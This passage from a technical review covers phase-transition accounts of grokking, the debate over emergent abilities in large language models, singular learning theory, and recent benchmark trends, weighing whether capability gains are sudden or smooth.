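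Bi and colleagues then measured how much the final state varied between random starts. At a true transition, the peak of this variation keeps growing with size, while for a smooth change it levels off. They fitted a formula for each case and compared the two by the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which scores how well a formula fits given its number of parameters. The difference in favor of continued growth, ΔAIC, was 11.4 in the first sweep and 16.8 in the second. Since both formulas have two parameters, the data are about 300 times more probable under the growth formula in the first sweep and 4,400 times in the second.

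These ratios apply only to the two formulas compared, and another smooth formula might do better. Each prime contributes a single peak, and the largest prime is less than eight times the smallest. The network stayed the same size throughout, whereas in the thermodynamic limit it grows without bound. The test compares networks late in training as the amount of data varies, so it provides little evidence about how abruptly any one network improves over time.

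It is still unclear whether the transition is first-order or continuous, because two pieces of evidence conflict. At a first-order transition, some runs should end in one state and some in the other, so the order parameter's distribution should have two peaks and the Binder cumulant's minimum should be negative. Extrapolated to infinite size, that minimum was 0.001 ± 0.157 in the first sweep, which points weakly to a continuous transition, and −0.67 ± 0.11 in the second, which points to a first-order one. But the distributions had a single peak even for the two largest primes. A few extreme runs can also make the cumulant negative, because it depends on fourth powers, so the missing second peak is a good reason to withhold judgment.

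### Rival accounts

Žunkovič and Ilievski (2022), in *Grokking phase transitions in learning local rules with gradient descent*, had already solved models in which grokking is a continuous transition in training time. They noted that earlier theorists had derived a first-order transition only for discrete weights. In their simplest model, each input is a single number, and a gap separates the two classes. Training moves a boundary towards the gap. Training error vanishes when the boundary passes the last misclassified training example, and error on new cases vanishes later, when the boundary enters the gap. The boundary slows as it nears its resting point, so the delay can be long if that point lies just inside the gap.

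The error in this model falls to zero in a straight line, with no jump and no barrier. The delayed improvement is small because, with ten training examples per class, the error on new cases already averages only about 5 per cent when the training error reaches zero. The model shows how perfect generalization can lag behind a perfect training score, but it does not reproduce the late rise in accuracy from near chance seen in modular addition.

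In *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025) compare grokking to the behavior of glass. A liquid that cools too quickly gets stuck in a disordered state, then changes very slowly towards a more stable one. Zhang and colleagues liken memorization to the rapid cooling and generalization to the slow relaxation. They also built an optimizer that eliminates grokking, and report that it finds solutions that generalize despite large weights. Bi and colleagues consider a phase transition a more natural explanation of their own results, because slow relaxation alone does not obviously explain why curves from different sizes cross at the same training fraction. But their runs stopped after at most 40,000 steps, so some networks they counted as not having grokked might have grokked later.

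In a third account, the transition is still first-order, but the delay is the time the network takes to escape a metastable state. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (Ersoy and Wiesner, 2026) studies three-layer linear networks with a penalty on large weights. The penalty creates metastable states in which the network has learned some features of the data but not others. Training on small random batches of examples adds noise, which can eventually push the network out of such a state. From a random start, a network reached the best state in about 10 passes through the data. When Ersoy and Wiesner started it in a metastable state, it stayed there for about 5,500 passes and then improved abruptly.

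The logarithm of the escape time rose linearly with the batch size divided by the learning rate (R² = 0.991), as the theory of noise-driven escape predicts. With only 25 training examples, a trapped network also showed a gap between training and test error that closed abruptly after about 1,500 passes through the data. The experiments show that trapping can produce such delays, but not that it does so in ordinary grokking, where networks start from random weights. Random starts led to no trapping in these experiments. Ersoy and Wiesner suggest that the name grokking may cover several mechanisms.

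Results from modular addition support that suggestion. In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) held the overall size of a network's weights at chosen levels during training. The delay before grokking grew exponentially with that size, roughly doubling with each increase equal to 10 per cent of the size at which the network normally groks. They used the full training set at every step, which removes the batch noise that drives escape in Ersoy and Wiesner's account, but the networks still grokked.

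## 2022 to 2026: emergent abilities and sudden capability gains

A small network can fully learn modular addition, which is a single rule, whereas a large language model acquires many abilities by learning to predict the next word in human writing. Since 2022, researchers have disagreed about whether those abilities arrive suddenly as models grow. Both sides use the term "phase transition", but few researchers on either side rely on the perceptron results.

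Physicists who study learning do cite those results. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) lists the 1992 paper by Seung and colleagues among its references. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) covers sharp transitions in the load α, in solvable models that it describes as idealized. In the interview *Lenka Zdeborová* (2024), the physicist connects this kind of transition to language models. In a simplified model that her group solved, the network attends only to the positions of words until the number of training examples passes a threshold, after which it attends only to their meanings. She calls this "a baby step toward understanding emergent properties in large language models".

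Most writers on language models do not start from the perceptron theory. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, cite Kinzel's review but not the 1992 paper. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, compare jumps in test scores to water boiling and do not cite the 1992 paper either. The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt started from "More Is Different", a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson. Their arguments may still be right, but the proofs in the perceptron theory do not establish them.

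### Why some researchers expect jumps

Steinhardt argued in 2022 that more of the same thing can bring a change in kind. He called any such change emergence and kept "phase transition" for the sharp cases. He gave four main examples:

- Machine learning became practical once storage was cheap. The price of a gigabyte fell from over $100,000 in 1981 to about $9,000 in 1990.
- Deep neural networks overtook simpler methods once data and computing power were plentiful.
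- The language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 could pick up a task from instructions or a few examples in the prompt, although nobody had trained them to do so.
- Small networks grokked.

Steinhardt dated these changes to about 1995, 2015, 2020 and 2021. He concluded that trends will break increasingly often, which makes extrapolation a poor guide to future AI, but he admitted that his selection probably favors recent events. The examples also have little in common with a learning curve. Cheap storage and computing power changed a whole research field over decades, the abilities of GPT-3 appear in comparisons between models of different sizes, and grokking happens within one training run.

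Jason Wei and colleagues gave the debate its usual definition of emergence in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). An ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating the smaller models' scores. Three-digit addition is a standard example. According to Krakauer and colleagues, a model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable weights) got 1 per cent of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8 per cent, and one with 175 billion got 80 per cent. These scores include no model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so we can't tell from them how abrupt the rise was.

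Researchers in singular learning theory have a mathematical reason to expect jumps. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed the theory for models in which different weights can produce exactly the same outputs, as happens in neural networks. Its learner is Bayesian: it gives every setting of the weights a probability and updates these probabilities as examples arrive. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, explain how such a learner chooses between two solutions. It favors the one with the lower value of

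nℓ + λ log n,

where n is the number of examples, ℓ is the solution's average loss, and λ measures its complexity. In simple cases, λ is half the number of independent directions in which changing the weights makes the loss worse.

Suppose a complex solution has a loss 0.01 lower than a simple one and a λ 5 higher. The simple solution is favored until n reaches about 4,170. The odds go from nearly 80 to one in its favor 500 examples before that point to more than 80 to one against it 500 examples after. The perceptron's jump similarly comes from a trade-off between accuracy and the number of weight settings available.

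Some of these researchers want to detect transitions because they think most of the risk in training lies in sudden, undesired changes to a model's values or capabilities. They concede that some dangerous capabilities may appear gradually, but they start with the sudden ones because those are the hardest to anticipate. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also worry that, with limited data, the learner may prefer a simple solution that does not do what its designers intended over a more accurate one that does.

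### All-or-nothing scoring

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in 2023 that many reported jumps come from the way researchers score answers. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others. If one wrong step makes the answer wrong, the model solves the problem with probability p^10.

| Accuracy per step | Problems solved |
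|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 95% | 59.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

When a problem with many steps counts as solved only if every step is correct, a model can improve from 50 to 70 per cent accuracy on each step and still appear unable to solve it. Most of the visible gain comes after accuracy per step passes 80 per cent. Counting correct steps instead would give a smooth curve.

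Similar arithmetic removes the jump from the addition scores. If the answer has four digits and the model gets each one right independently, scores of 1, 8 and 80 per cent correspond to 32, 53 and 95 per cent of digits right. Accuracy per digit therefore rises more per doubling of model size between the two smaller models than between the two larger ones. Digits are not independent in real addition because of carrying, but the example shows that a jump in the raw scores is weak evidence of a sudden gain in ability.

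Stanford's *Emergent abilities* (2026), a set of lecture slides, describes how Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on addition and multiplication, using four OpenAI models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. They predicted a jump in accuracy but not in token edit distance, which counts how many tokens (the pieces of text a model handles) are wrong. Krakauer and colleagues report that a continuous score turned the jump into a smooth rise for some of the abilities Wei and colleagues had called emergent. Schaeffer and colleagues also tried to create jumps by scoring image-reconstruction networks with a deliberately discontinuous measure.

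Small tests can have the same effect, as Quanta Magazine notes in its account of the work. A model that solves one problem in a thousand has a 90 per cent chance of scoring zero on a 100-problem test.

Schaeffer and colleagues do not deny that larger models can do more. In practice, the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters, since a program with one wrong line may not run. Boaz Barak's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) gives the example of an athlete whose jumps can get steadily higher but who starts clearing a hurdle quite suddenly. A smooth measure helps forecasters only if they know in advance which measure to follow and what value the task requires.

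The scoring argument also doesn't explain some jumps. Angelica Chen and colleagues found a sudden drop in a language model's loss as the model acquired an internal structure for syntax. Loss is a continuous measure, so all-or-nothing scoring can't have produced that drop.

### What "emergence" should mean

Krakauer and colleagues object mainly to the use of the word "emergence". In the study of complex systems, it means that a few large-scale variables are enough to describe a system without tracking its parts. Fluid dynamics, for example, describes water without following each molecule. An abrupt change is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence in this sense. A computer program that fails until someone adds its last component improves suddenly, but they would not call that emergence. They want evidence from inside the network that it has reorganized, and they consider the syntax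 result a good candidate.

They also doubt that jumps in language models resemble physical transitions, because nobody has shown that these models have distinct phases, and because temperature is a single quantity, whereas "scale" combines the amount and content of the training text with the many parameters of a changing network. The second reason weakens comparisons between models that differ in several ways at once, but it does not apply to an experiment that varies one quantity and holds the rest fixed. Their definition also does not settle whether dangerous capabilities could arrive without warning, since a sudden gain would be just as hard to prepare for whatever it was called.

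### Evidence from language models

Hong and Hong looked for a transition in a very small model. They trained a transformer with 3.6 million parameters five times, from different random starts, to write Shakespeare one character at a time. Around step 240, the average length of its correct words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters. The number of different incorrect words peaked and then collapsed, and two statistics describing how regularly words occurred changed sharply. The training and validation losses stayed smooth.

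Hong and Hong's measures all depend on an all-or-nothing label, although the paper describes them as continuous and therefore safe from Schaeffer's objection. A word counts as correct only if it appears in the training text, so one wrong letter usually makes it incorrect. By default, the model also chose the most probable next character, so its output could switch when one probability rose above another. Either feature can make smooth learning look sudden. Hong and Hong also studied only one model size and left for later work whether the change sharpens with size, which Bi and colleagues tested for grokking. Hong and Hong's result is therefore weak evidence for a true transition.

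Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues (2024), in *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*, look for the points where the probabilities that a model assigns to different outputs change most. They compare the probabilities before and after each point, without scoring the outputs. In Pythia, a family of openly released language models, they found a large change at the start of training and later ones at times that depended on the prompt. For very short prompts, the average change peaked near 20,000, 40,000 and 80,000 training steps. At each of these peaks, the output changed at one saved version of the model and then returned almost to what it had been.

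The method also picks up sharp changes that have nothing to do with ability. When the prompt is a bare number, Pythia's output changes abruptly as that number goes from 2020 to 2021, probably because the models encode numbers just below 2021 as one token and numbers from 2021 up as two. Arnold and colleagues count any sudden shift in behavior as a phase transition, a much looser definition than physicists use for learning curves.

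Some changes may not show up in the usual plots. Singular learning theorist Daniel Murfet, interviewed by Filan in *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, describes four or five stages in the training of language models with about three million parameters. The loss curve shows only faint traces of these stages. Murfet says it is still unclear whether such transitions matter in very large models.

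### From perceptrons to AI capabilities

The 1992 result supports a prediction of sudden capability gains only if several further assumptions hold. One is that the horizontal axes measure equivalent quantities. The perceptron's error jumps as the load α (examples per weight) rises, whereas Wei and colleagues compare models of different sizes, and Hong and Hong follow one model through training. Developers usually train larger models on more data. If data and parameters both grow tenfold, α stays the same, and the theory gives no reason to expect a jump.

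The load for a single skill may grow even while α for the whole network stays constant. If a skill takes up a fixed number of weights and a fixed share of the training examples bears on it, ten times as much data gives ten times as many examples per relevant weight, and the skill could pass a critical load. A hypothetical skill might need 50,000 weights, appear in one example per million, and have the binary perceptron's critical load of 1.245. The network would then acquire it after about 62 billion examples. A real forecast would require measuring these quantities for an actual skill, and a network may not set aside a definite group of weights for each skill.

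Another assumption is that training reaches the settled state the theory describes. Singular learning theory has a similar gap between a Bayesian learner and ordinary training. In a discussion with Filan, Murfet says that nobody has yet rigorously justified the step from one to the other, and Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues treat it as a hypothesis. Training that doesn't reach the settled state could hide a jump the theory predicts, as with trapped perceptrons, or produce one without a first-order transition, as in the plateaus of online learning.

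The perceptron's jump to zero error also requires a realizable rule. A language model cannot reach zero error, because human writing is not fully predictable.

Finally, the perceptron learns one rule, whereas a language model's loss averages over many skills. If the model learns each skill suddenly but at a different time, the average can still fall smoothly. Viering and Loog describe a related debate in psychology, in which some researchers argued that individual learning curves are exponential even though their average looks like a power law. The research institute IAIFI describes simple models of how skills might interact. In one, skills compete for a network's capacity, which moves to the next skill when the network finishes learning one. In another, the network can start learning each skill only after finishing the previous one. A smooth loss curve is therefore equally compatible with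 sudden and gradual gains in single skills.

### Single benchmarks and aggregate measures

Scores on a single benchmark can rise very fast. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems run by the research group Epoch AI. The best score was about 5 per cent at its launch in July 2025. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

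The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, has risen more steadily. Epoch AI calculated in September 2026 that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November, according to *The Epoch Brief*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, up from 169. That score was above the earlier trend, but the five-point gain equals only about four months of progress at the earlier rate.

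Steady improvement in general ability can produce a steep rise on one benchmark. If the odds of solving a typical Tier 4 problem grow by a factor of about 1.6 every month, the score rises from 5 to 97.6 per cent in 14 months. It passes 50 per cent after six months and takes about nine months to go from 10 to 90 per cent, with no threshold involved. Two scores aren't enough to show whether progress followed this path. The index can't rule out jumps either, since it may average over abilities that each arrived suddenly.

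Fast progress alone therefore does not show a transition. Benchmark records do not allow the kind of test that Bi and colleagues applied to grokking, because they plot scores against dates, and developers changed their models, data, training methods and computing power over the same months. Logarithmic axes, which Wei and colleagues used for model size, can also make slow changes look abrupt. On a logarithmic plot running from one to a million training steps, a rise that fills a twentieth of the width takes as long as it takes the number of steps to double.
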